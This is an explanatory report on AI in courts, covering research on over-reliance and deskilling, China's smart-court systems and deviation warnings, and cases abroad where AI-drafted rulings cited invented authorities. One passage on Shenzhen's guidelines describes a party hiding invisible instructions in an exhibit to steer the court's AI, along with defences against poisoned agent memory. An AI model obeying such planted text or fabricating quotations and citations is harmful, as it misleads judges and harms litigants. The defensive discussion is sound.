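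The same analysis was then applied to an older dataset of 1,621 people who saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it.

Dialogue may help people catch errors, because they can ask questions until they find an inconsistency. But the two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and no one randomly assigned people to dialogue or fixed advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could chat as much as they liked and still lost accuracy, although hidden instructions made the chatbot stick to its wrong answer. A draft ruling is more like fixed advice, unless the judge questions the system about it.

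Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with no special training in the task. Experienced professionals may respond less to advice, which could help or harm their decisions. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied Norwegian doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Software marked possible polyps (small growths) on the live video. Less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of examinations with the software, up from 31.9% before. The rate for experienced doctors did not change significantly.

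Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been averse to using the tool effectively, which would be under-reliance. They may also have needed it less. The trial data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which polyps both the doctor and the software missed. Researchers have also run trials with judges, and they face a similar difficulty whenever a case has no agreed answer.

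### Do people and AI do better together?

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on systems older than today's chatbots. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

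The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$), but did better than either alone when people were better ($g = 0.46$). One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

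In the hotel-review experiment, people would have gained four points by accepting every answer. They were less accurate than the AI because they rejected more good advice than bad, as in the worked example. They may well have accepted many wrong answers too, but a comparison of overall accuracy cannot show that, so the negative average is not evidence of over-reliance.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the same team's successor for generative AI, and it used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the experiments varied so widely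 that neither average predicts much about a particular court. But the pattern closely matches the 2024 one and comes from an almost entirely different set of studies.

Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is relevant to the Halden draft, where the AI did every part and the judge's role was to approve the whole.

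A possible objection is that these experiments give people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers were correct. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone ($g = 0.30$), although the uncertainty range includes zero.

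None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain this. If Berger and colleagues are right, the average result understates what people can learn to do with AI. That may not be true for judges, though. People learn poorly from late or noisy feedback, as Berger and colleagues note, and a reversal on appeal is usually both.

### Loss of skill

Over-reliance occurs while a person is using a system, whereas loss of skill appears when the person has to work without it. Either can happen without the other. A judge could sign AI drafts unread for a year and still read a case file well when she had to. Another judge who carefully checks every draft could become worse at writing one from scratch.

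The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, doctors used the software or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

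Attributing this fall to AI assumes that doctors would have kept finding adenomas at about the old rate without it. The study cannot test this because all four centers introduced the software. If the rate at similar centers without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months (invented figures), about two thirds of the fall in the study would have had some other cause. Random allocation does not solve this problem, because it determined which patients had AI, not which doctors had been exposed to it.

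Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and about half of the 1,382 used AI. The patients examined without AI were somewhat younger than before and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

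The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so doctors with nearly twice as many patients may simply have hurried. Rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The examinations *with* AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the rate would also fall both with and without AI if the new patients had fewer adenomas, or if everyone was rushed.

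The before-and-after comparison therefore does not establish that AI caused the fall. In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers who led it say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but question whether it is simply a loss. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and turn their attention to other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads.

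The Norwegian trial tested how well doctors find polyps after AI is taken away. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the third. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

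This trial also lacks a comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a moderate loss or gain. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline, if real, may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would point to a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite fits this explanation, since people moved their eyes less when they used AI to look for polyps.

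*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. People who learn a task with AI from the start face a different risk, which is that they may never acquire the skill. The little evidence on them is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later got better results than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors. The trainees also had to steer the camera and examine the bowel themselves, while the software only marked the picture. A junior judge who starts from finished drafts would get much less practice.

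## What do China's smart courts do, and how do they steer judges?

Chinese courts began to automate parts of a judge's work long before language models existed. A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to *China*, the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system. The smart courts programme followed in the 2010s. Courts moved filing, evidence and hearings online, and developers later used data from these digital records to build tools that advise judges.

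The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a policy document for all Chinese courts, gave courts until 2025 to have a working range of AI tools and until 2030 to have high-level AI support throughout a case. Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, cites a 2023 report in which over 97% of courts had software that suggests similar cases and 91% had sentencing tools. These figures don't show how often judges use the tools.

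### A theft case in Shanghai

Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai use a system called "206" to handle criminal cases. The city's High People's Court built it with the technology company iFlytek. More than 400 officials from the police, the prosecution service and the courts advised the company on the legal standards to build into the system.

When the police arrest someone for theft, the system first checks whether the file contains every piece of evidence that such a case requires. Official media presented this as a remedy for wrongful convictions, which they blamed on weak or illegal evidence, careless examination and differences between officials. The Blavatnik survey mentions a Shanghai police officer who said in 2019 that the software made it impossible to invent or omit evidence. The check could well catch a missing document, but it is hard to see how it would expose a convincing false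 one.

The system then finds similar cases and predicts a sentence. Wu and Lin explain in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that it uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven them. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a plea procedure that offers leniency for admitting guilt, so the defendant may hear the prediction before any judge does. A prosecutor can tell the suspect that the system predicts three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a plea. Defense lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it.

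In data Wu and Lin obtained from Shanghai's prosecution service, cases with AI assistance took 23% less time, and judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. The AI may have brought recommendations closer to what courts normally impose, but prosecutors may also have used it more in simple cases, where judges would have agreed anyway. The 206 system also makes recommendations to judges, so some of the agreement may come from both sides consulting the same software.

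Their fieldwork also found anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimate toward it. When prosecutors saw the recommended sentence first, they found it very hard to depart from, even if the facts might have justified a different one.

### Similar cases and deviation warnings

Judges in several places can look up what courts did in comparable cases. For drunk driving, a judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the amount of damage, and the software displays the average sentence in past cases with the same factors. The judge may disregard this average.

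A deviation warning comes later, once the judge has a sentence in mind. The platform of the Jiangsu High People's Court reads the case file, predicts a sentence, compares it with the judge's and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. A simple version of the calculation, which may not be Jiangsu's exact formula, would be

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{|\text{judge's sentence} - \text{predicted sentence}|}{\text{predicted sentence}}.$$

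If the system predicts 24 months for a theft and the judge chooses 15, the deviation is 9/24, or 37.5%. This would trigger a warning if the threshold were 30%, but not if it were 40%. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how far a judge can depart from the prediction without triggering a warning.

The choice of comparison cases matters at least as much. Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a study based on fieldwork and court documents, reports that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. Some platforms propose a correction along with the warning.

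All this is surprising because past rulings have little formal weight in China. Chinese judges may not cite prior decisions as the basis for a judgment (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, 2019). A similar case on the judge's screen can therefore influence the sentence without appearing in the reasons, and a defendant who would have disputed the comparison may never learn of it.

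### A property dispute in Kunshan

Civil cases often depend on a question that has no numerical answer, so the software mainly contributes text. *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*, a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, describes a property case before Judge Zhao Yating in Kunshan, Jiangsu province. An AI assistant sorted the file, summarized the facts and highlighted the main legal questions, including whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe. After the hearing, Zhao generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with one click.

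Zhao said that the language still needed work but that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory", so the draft apparently contained an outcome, not just a summary of the arguments. The judge had already held the hearing and may have reached the same view without the draft. But the assistant had also selected the legal questions before the hearing, so it played some part in forming the judge's view.

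Judges at a court elsewhere in Jiangsu were less enthusiastic. They told Luo that the drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice" and left little room for their own views before the text became final. Neither account shows what is typical, because state media had an incentive to choose a success and Luo does not say how many judges shared the complaint.

### Shenzhen's language-model system

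Shenzhen, a technology center of about 17 million people, has gone furthest in bringing these functions together. In June 2024, its Intermediate People's Court launched a system built on large language models that covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. The middle column of the table is based on *Shenzhen's Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government Services* (2025), by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat. The last column adds ways each stage could affect the result.

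| Stage | What the software does | Possible influence on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Checks whether a claim meets the filing requirements | An unusual claim may look defective |
| Reading the file | Organizes the documents and extracts information | The judge may miss whatever it leaves out |
| Hearing | Analyzes the case, shows relevant rules and drafts an outline for the hearing | The outline suggests what to ask |
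| Writing | Drafts the ruling from key information that the judge has confirmed | The draft supplies the reasons |
| Monitoring | Tracks every stage and warns of possible problems | Warnings may discourage unusual rulings |

At its best, the system prompts a judge to examine a case more closely. In China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), Judge Fu Luqi describes a loan case in which it detected discrepancies between agreements. Fu then asked further questions and settled a long-running dispute in a single hearing. By contrast, Judge Lind's summary omitted the one document that should have made her stop.

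China Daily also reports that courts used the system in 95% of Shenzhen's civil, commercial and administrative cases. "Used" can mean tasks other than drafting rulings, however. By March 2025 the system had helped draft about 160,000 rulings. The city's courts closed 87,000 civil and commercial cases in the third quarter of 2024 alone. At that rate, they would have closed about 260,000 in nine months. Even if every draft was for a different civil or commercial case, the system would have helped draft rulings in only about three fifths of them. By 2026 it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to the *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* from the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), which works with the court on judicial AI.

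### Did AI raise Shenzhen's output by half?

Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. The national average in 2024 was 354, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026).

Smart courts probably save some time. China Daily reports that preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes. But the headline figure is only a before-and-after comparison, and several other things could have contributed to the rise.

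An increase of 249 cases per judge, to 744, implies a starting point of 495 in 2024. But China Daily reported at the beginning of 2025 that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges and over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge. From a starting point of 600, the increase is about 24%, not 50%. The two figures may count different things, such as cases received and cases closed, and readers need to know what each one counts to judge how much AI helped.

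Changes in the number of judges also affect closures per judge. From July to September 2024, just after the launch, civil and commercial closures rose by 31% while closures per judge rose by 48.5%, from 33 to 49 a month. For both figures to be right, the number of judges counted must have fallen by about 12%, so part of the increase per judge came from dividing the cases among fewer people. The 2025 figure could have the same problem.

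The number of cases judges close also depends on how many are filed, and more were filed in 2025. The Supreme People's Court (2026) said in its annual report to the national legislature that courts nationwide closed 36.2 million cases, up 8.9%. Loan disputes, which are the largest category of civil case and often repetitive, rose by about 14%.

A change in procedure may also have affected the count. Before 2025, courts often tried mediation first and registered a case only if it failed. Since then they have registered cases first and mediated afterward. The national statistics exclude disputes settled by mediation to keep the two years comparable. If Shenzhen's figure includes them, some of the increase comes from disputes of a kind that courts often didn't register before.

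The comparison with Guangdong shows that Shenzhen's judges handle more cases than others in the province, but not that their output grew faster. To test that, researchers would need to know how much output rose in similar courts without the system. AsiaNews reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces have already adopted the system. If others join at different times, researchers may soon be able to compare early adopters with late ones.

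Courts can also close more cases while their rulings get worse. Shenzhen reported that by March 2025 the average case closed 38 days sooner and the appeal rate had fallen by 24%. Appeals may have fallen because rulings improved, because judges explained them more clearly, or because losing parties saw less point in appealing to a court that used the same tools. Appeals also became less common across China in 2025, including in places without Shenzhen's system.

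### The Faxin model and its tests

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, its own large language model for legal work. A Tsinghua University laboratory and the company Modelbest developed the model, and the court's publishing house manages the project. Sprick lists four sources of training data: almost 160 million published judgments, a smaller database of selected cases, a legal reference library, and an internal service where court staff get official answers to legal questions.

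The last source gives the center an unusual way to influence judges. The service has produced over 890,000 answers, most of which the court has not made public (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*). A model trained on them could pass on the court's preferred reading of a law to judges across the country, but the parties to a case could not read the answer that reading came from.

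It is unclear how the court tested Faxin, so Sprick looks at the tests that Chinese researchers use on similar models. Some are safety tests, which in China cover political content as well as matters such as discrimination. ShieldLM, a tool from Tsinghua, uses almost 15,000 queries to test how models handle sensitive topics such as politics and religion. Faxin's makers promise "correct political orientation" in their marketing, so they probably ran tests of this kind.

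LawBench, from a group led by a laboratory at Nanjing University, tests how well models remember, understand and apply the law. The models tested did very well at predicting sentences and calculating damages, but much worse when they had to cite specific articles of law or apply them accurately. Results for Faxin are not available, and newer models may do better.

If Faxin has the same weakness, it could be good at guessing what a court would decide but poor at explaining why. That would be awkward in a drafting tool, because a judge who finds the outcome normal has less reason to check the articles cited for it.

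### Deciding before or after the draft

Shenzhen has a partial answer to the worry that judges will adopt whatever the machine proposes. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied the court's system, which they describe as arguably the first systematic use of a language model to write judicial opinions anywhere. They found a sequence of three steps:

1. The judge makes an initial decision.
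2. The model writes reasons for that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasons and issues the judgment.

Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat also describes the judge choosing the result first and the software then drafting a ruling to match. Liu and Li expect this to remain typical however good the technology becomes, because judges, not machines, are accountable for the outcome.

With this sequence, Judge Lind would have had to decide who should win before seeing a draft, so she could not simply have adopted the machine's outcome. But she might still have relied on its summary, and in Shenzhen the software also organizes the file and prepares the hearing before the judge decides. If she had never seen the email on page 612, she could have decided independently to dismiss the claim and still been wrong.

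Liu and Li warn instead that a model that writes reasons for whatever the judge has decided may strengthen the judge's existing beliefs and amplify any errors or biases behind them. The model would write an equally persuasive ruling for Halden or Orsa, depending on Judge Lind's hunch, so she couldn't tell from the quality of the text whether her hunch was right.

Judges can be less biased when they write out their own reasons before deciding. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* describes experiments with serving Chinese judges, some of whom received material designed to give them negative feelings about a defendant. The material had significantly less effect on judges who had to write down their reasons first than on those who decided straight away. The Shenzhen sequence removes this step, since the judge decides first and the model writes the first draft.

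The experiments did not involve AI, though, and judges in Shenzhen must still revise the text, which may make them reconsider. Liu and Li tested their own concern on real judges and found mixed evidence. The risk is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it makes rulings worse.

In the courts Luo studied, judges worked in the reverse order, starting from outcomes the software recommended and then looking for precedents to support them. This risks over-reliance in the usual sense, because the judge may adopt the software's mistake. Deciding before consulting the software protects against that, but it leaves the judge's own mistake in place and better argued. No survey shows which order is more common in China.

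Accountability may not be enough to keep judges deciding cases before the software drafts the judgment. In spring 2026 the Shenzhen court and several research institutes issued guidelines on AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Meng and Liu (2026), who drafted the Chinese text of the guidelines, warn that judges could delegate too much out of convenience and weaken their own powers. Their example is a judge who orders the software to "generate the judgment" and ignores the fact-finding and legal reasoning in between. Liu, who also co-wrote the Shenzhen case study, expects judges to go on deciding first but evidently thinks they need rules to keep them doing so.

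The guidelines prohibit agents from offering one-click "judgment suggestions" or conclusions, and call for developers to block such requests. A person must confirm every important step. If courts elsewhere adopted the ban, they could accept a one-click draft like the one in Kunshan only if the judge had already supplied the outcome. But the guidelines are meant as a reference for courts and developers, and are not a national law.

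The order of steps does not prevent a party from hiding instructions to the software inside an image or a scanned document. Orsa, for instance, could submit an exhibit with invisible text telling the system to ignore any emails about delay. The guidelines therefore also prohibit courts, in principle, from feeding raw case documents directly to an agent, and require them to clear the agent's memory between tasks so that one false entry does not affect later cases.

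### Pressure from inside the court

Whether judges use their freedom to disagree depends partly on how much extra work it takes. A judge can finish a case by accepting the draft but has to write another one after rejecting it, in a court that averages 744 cases per judge. Shenzhen publishes this average and compares it with the rest of the province, so managers have an interest in keeping it high. Zhu's article also quotes an experienced judge who says that courts have performance indicators even for the advice they give to companies.

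Judges' superiors also read many draft rulings. The Supreme People's Court reports that court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, equivalent to 39% of cases closed that year. The court's president, Zhang Jun, says this differs from the older system of administrative approval. Still, a judge who expects a superior to read a ruling has a reason to avoid one that would surprise them.

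Software extends this supervision to every case. The Supreme People's Court is moving all courts onto one national platform, which it says will replace after-the-fact supervision with warnings before and during the event. One provincial high court told Luo that the change was a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

According to Luo, when the software warns that a ruling deviates from similar cases, the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before proceeding. Judges who conform do not have to explain anything. Suppose a judge thinks 15 months is slightly fairer than the predicted 24, but is not certain. If both sentences took the same effort, the judge would choose 15. If 15 also requires a memo and a conversation with a superior, 24 begins to look reasonable. The warnings can therefore steer the judge toward 24 without forbidding 15 or removing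 the judge's formal authority.

Sprick suggests that judges may find it comforting to let AI "share responsibility" for a difficult decision, especially in a politically sensitive case. Legally, however, the judge alone remains responsible for the ruling.

### Must Chinese judges consult AI?

Article 5 of the 2022 opinions of China's Supreme People's Court gives every user the right to decide whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it at any time. It also says that AI may never make a decision in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and that its results are for reference only. The Blavatnik survey likewise describes judges as free to ignore recommended sentences. A 2022 press report said that judges in China must consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its advice, but the official texts do not support this as a national rule.

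But the press report was partly right about how some courts work. Luo found that judges had to search for similar cases before ruling and justify deviations to their superiors. This is narrower than a duty to consult AI about everything, and judges explain themselves to court leaders rather than in the judgment. Still, the two requirements may feel much the same to a judge who wants to depart from the computed result.

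Article 5 of the 2022 opinions lets users decline assistance, but article 10 encourages courts to develop deviation warnings for judicial management. A judge who declines to look at similar cases could still trigger a warning, because the warnings serve the judge's supervisors.

The Supreme People's Court repeated its position in the report that Zhang delivered on March 9, 2026. It promised to develop AI for trials "steadily and prudently", keep it in an assisting role, and ensure that only judges bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) called this a red line. The statement rules out an AI judge but does not settle how much of a ruling may be prepared by software or how much weight a superior may give a warning.

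### Consistency or conformity?

Officials justify these systems first as a way to treat people equally. Two people who commit the same theft should not receive different sentences because one judge is strict and the other lenient. Software that shows both judges what sentences others have given is an inexpensive way to reduce such differences. It may also help courts with few experienced judges, and the 206 system's evidence checks could protect defendants from careless investigations.

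Courts are also seriously overloaded. They received 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, and the Supreme People's Court lists the shortage of judges relative to cases among its main difficulties. In Hainan, a drafting system has cut the time needed to produce judgments by more than half, according to the Blavatnik survey. Faster judgments matter to people waiting for unpaid wages or compensation.

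The third official argument is that deviation warnings help expose corruption. A bribed judge has to produce an unusual result for somebody, and the warnings make such results easier to find. In 2025 the authorities disciplined 1,004 court staff for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement.

Critics reply that the software cannot distinguish a sentence influenced by a bribe from one that is unusual for a good reason. Suppose bribes account for 10 of 1,000 sentences, and 8 of those 10 are light enough to trigger a warning. Suppose also that 50 of the 990 honest sentences trigger one because the case is unusual. Then 8 of the 58 warnings, or 14%, point to a bribe. This is very useful to an inspector, because a sentence picked at random has only a 1% chance of involving one. But in six out of seven warnings, an honest judge would be asked to justify a proper decision, and some of those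 judges would presumably choose the normal sentence next time.

Consistency has the same difficulty. Suppose that half of the past thefts of a certain kind led to 10 months in prison and half to 20, so the software recommends 15. If every judge moves halfway toward the recommendation, the sentences become 12.5 and 17.5 months, and the gap shrinks from ten months to five. This is an improvement if the gap came from the judges' temperaments, but an injustice if the lighter sentences went to people who had stolen food for their children and the software has no variable for that. Later versions trained on the new sentences will also have less variation in their data, so a judge who still gives 10 months will look more unusual.

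Luo's larger objection is political. Chinese leaders have long regarded judges' discretion as a risk, and in Luo's view the smart courts reduce that discretion in both routine and sensitive cases. The higher authorities that choose the comparison cases can change how thousands of judges rule without a new law. Luo also reports that filing systems that search for keywords may reject complex or unconventional claims. Sprick adds that models trained to follow official values may carry political preferences into legal reasoning, particularly when a judge is looking for a safe answer.

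A defender of the programme could argue that Chinese judges were always supervised, and that an algorithm applying the same threshold to everyone may be fairer than a superior who intervenes for a friend. This is a strong argument against the idea that software has replaced independent judging. It is weaker if the parties cannot see which cases the software used for comparison, because a superior who chooses those cases can then favour a friend less visibly than before.

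The evidence on both sides has gaps. The Supreme People's Court says appeal and retrial rates were better than the national average in places that have tested its national platform for more than six months, but those places may have had better rates before the tests began. Luo's fieldwork provides an account of how warnings can discourage judges, but not of how often they do. Courts could help settle the matter by publishing how many warnings they issue, how often judges then change the sentence, and how many of the unchanged sentences are upheld on appeal.

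## How do judges elsewhere use chatbots, and what has gone wrong?

China's courts built AI into their case systems from the top down. In most other countries, individual judges and their staff decide whether to use a chatbot, and nobody keeps a full record of how they use it. The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of US federal judges in December 2025.

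### What US federal judges report

The researchers listed 1,738 active judges in the bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals courts and emailed a five-minute survey to 502 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. They used AI features in legal products such as Westlaw more than they used general chatbots.

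Judges most often used AI for legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). More judges (39.8%) said that other people in their chambers used AI for research, although a judge may not know everything the clerks do. A third of the judges allowed AI in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Of the judges, 45.5% said that court administration had offered no training, and another 15.7% were not sure.

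Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6%, or about 69, had used AI. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, and the figure for all federal judges would probably be between 53% and 70%. But 390 of the 502 judges did not answer. If none of those 390 had used AI, the true share among the 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible. But if the judges who did not answer used AI at half the rate of those who did, the share would be 38%, and it would be wrong to say that most federal judges have tried it.

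Jaitley and colleagues point out that the bias could go either way. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, or judges who use it may have preferred not to admit it. Linna argues, in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, that a random sample still gives a good basis for extrapolating to all federal judges. It is better than a poll of volunteers. The survey strongly suggests that more than a few enthusiasts use AI, but it can't establish that a majority do. It also provides almost no information about the appeals courts, because only six of their judges replied.

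The survey does not measure over-reliance, because it counts both a judge who ran one AI search last year and a judge who asks for a draft every morning as users. One respondent came close to describing over-reliance. This judge already worried, when editing work by human staff, about missing a nuance they would have caught by doing the work themselves, and thought AI multiplied that risk.

### Brazil's court-built tools

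Brazil's courts had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and Ferrari and colleagues describe judges there turning to AI for help. Some use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, often through personal subscriptions, to summarize files, transcribe hearings, compare witness statements or draft questions for witnesses. The courts have also been building their own AI systems.

| Tool | Court | What it does |
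|---|---|---|
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro State Court | Drafts decisions and summaries from the case file and past rulings |
| ChatJT | Labor courts | Helps judges write rulings that follow prevailing precedent |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Helps prepare draft rulings and assess cases |
| MARIA | Supreme Court | Drafts summaries and headnotes, which the justices edit |

A court that runs its own AI tool can decide which documents the tool searches and who may see the data. It has much less control over a judge's private chatbot subscription, and may not know that the judge has one. Since 2025, national rules have required Brazilian courts to list their AI tools in a central register.

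None of this makes a draft correct. Because ChatJT is shared, a misreading of precedent in it could turn up in labor courts all over the country, whereas a judge's misuse of a private chatbot mostly affects that judge's own cases.

VICTOR, an older and more limited tool that Brazil's Supreme Court introduced in 2019, checked whether an appeal raised one of 28 recurring constitutional issues. It returned "inconclusive" when it was uncertain, and a civil servant made the final determination in every case. Drafting tools rarely indicate so clearly when they have nothing useful to offer.

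### A Colombian judge quotes ChatGPT

In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a labor judge in Cartagena, Colombia, upheld a lower court's decision that a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees. His ruling included four questions to ChatGPT and its answers. One question was whether an autistic minor is exempt from paying for therapy, which was much the same question the court had to decide. ChatGPT answered that the child was exempt.

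Padilla disclosed in the ruling that he had used ChatGPT, and wrote that the purpose was to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision. The Constitutional Court held in judgment T-323 of 2024 that he had not violated due process, because he had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying a decision. The court still called on judges to be open about such use and to verify the software's output, and it ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

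The court's reasoning depends on the order of events, as does the Shenzhen procedure, in which the judge decides before the model writes. An outsider can check whether Padilla's legal grounds support his ruling without the chatbot's answers, but it is much harder to check when he decided, because a judge who asked ChatGPT first and looked up the law afterward could have written the same text.

### Two US rulings that judges withdrew

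In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings with serious errors. Both explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer wrote to the court that the opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cited cases and misstated how some of those cases had ended. According to Neals, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against the policies of both the chambers and the intern's law school. The draft went out before the usual review. Neals withdrew the opinion and wrote down the chambers' AI policy, which had previously been only verbal.

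Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in schools. The state's lawyers asked for clarification because the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements from people who did not appear in the record. Wingate replaced the order and later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help draft the original from information on the docket. That draft had not gone through the normal review. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, with copies of the cited cases attached.

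Neither judge used the AI personally, and the intern in Neals's chambers used it despite a ban there. If chambers staff use AI for research more than judges do, as the survey found, a judge's own caution offers limited protection, and much depends on how the judge checks other people's work. Attaching the cited cases is a good way to catch false quotations, but it would not reveal a relevant case that the draft never mentioned.

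### Two disputes in Quebec

A Quebec ruling gives the most detailed account of how invented authorities can support a decision, though the decision came from a private arbitrator, not a judge. An operator of supported housing claimed about C$1.2 million from a health authority for places that had stood empty. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the operator gave notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay. Quebec law doesn't allow a contract to change the statutory time limit for suing, so the parties argued over whether the 90-day deadline did so. In August 2025 the arbitrator held that it did not and dismissed the claim.

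The arbitrator supported this conclusion with an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The article was impossible to find. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the award did not exist. These were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning.

In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec annulled the arbitrator's decision in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). The health authority had argued that the court needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil court needs proof only on a balance of probabilities, and inferred from the invented sources that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to review the result.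 The ruling does not identify the tool or establish exactly what the arbitrator asked it to do.

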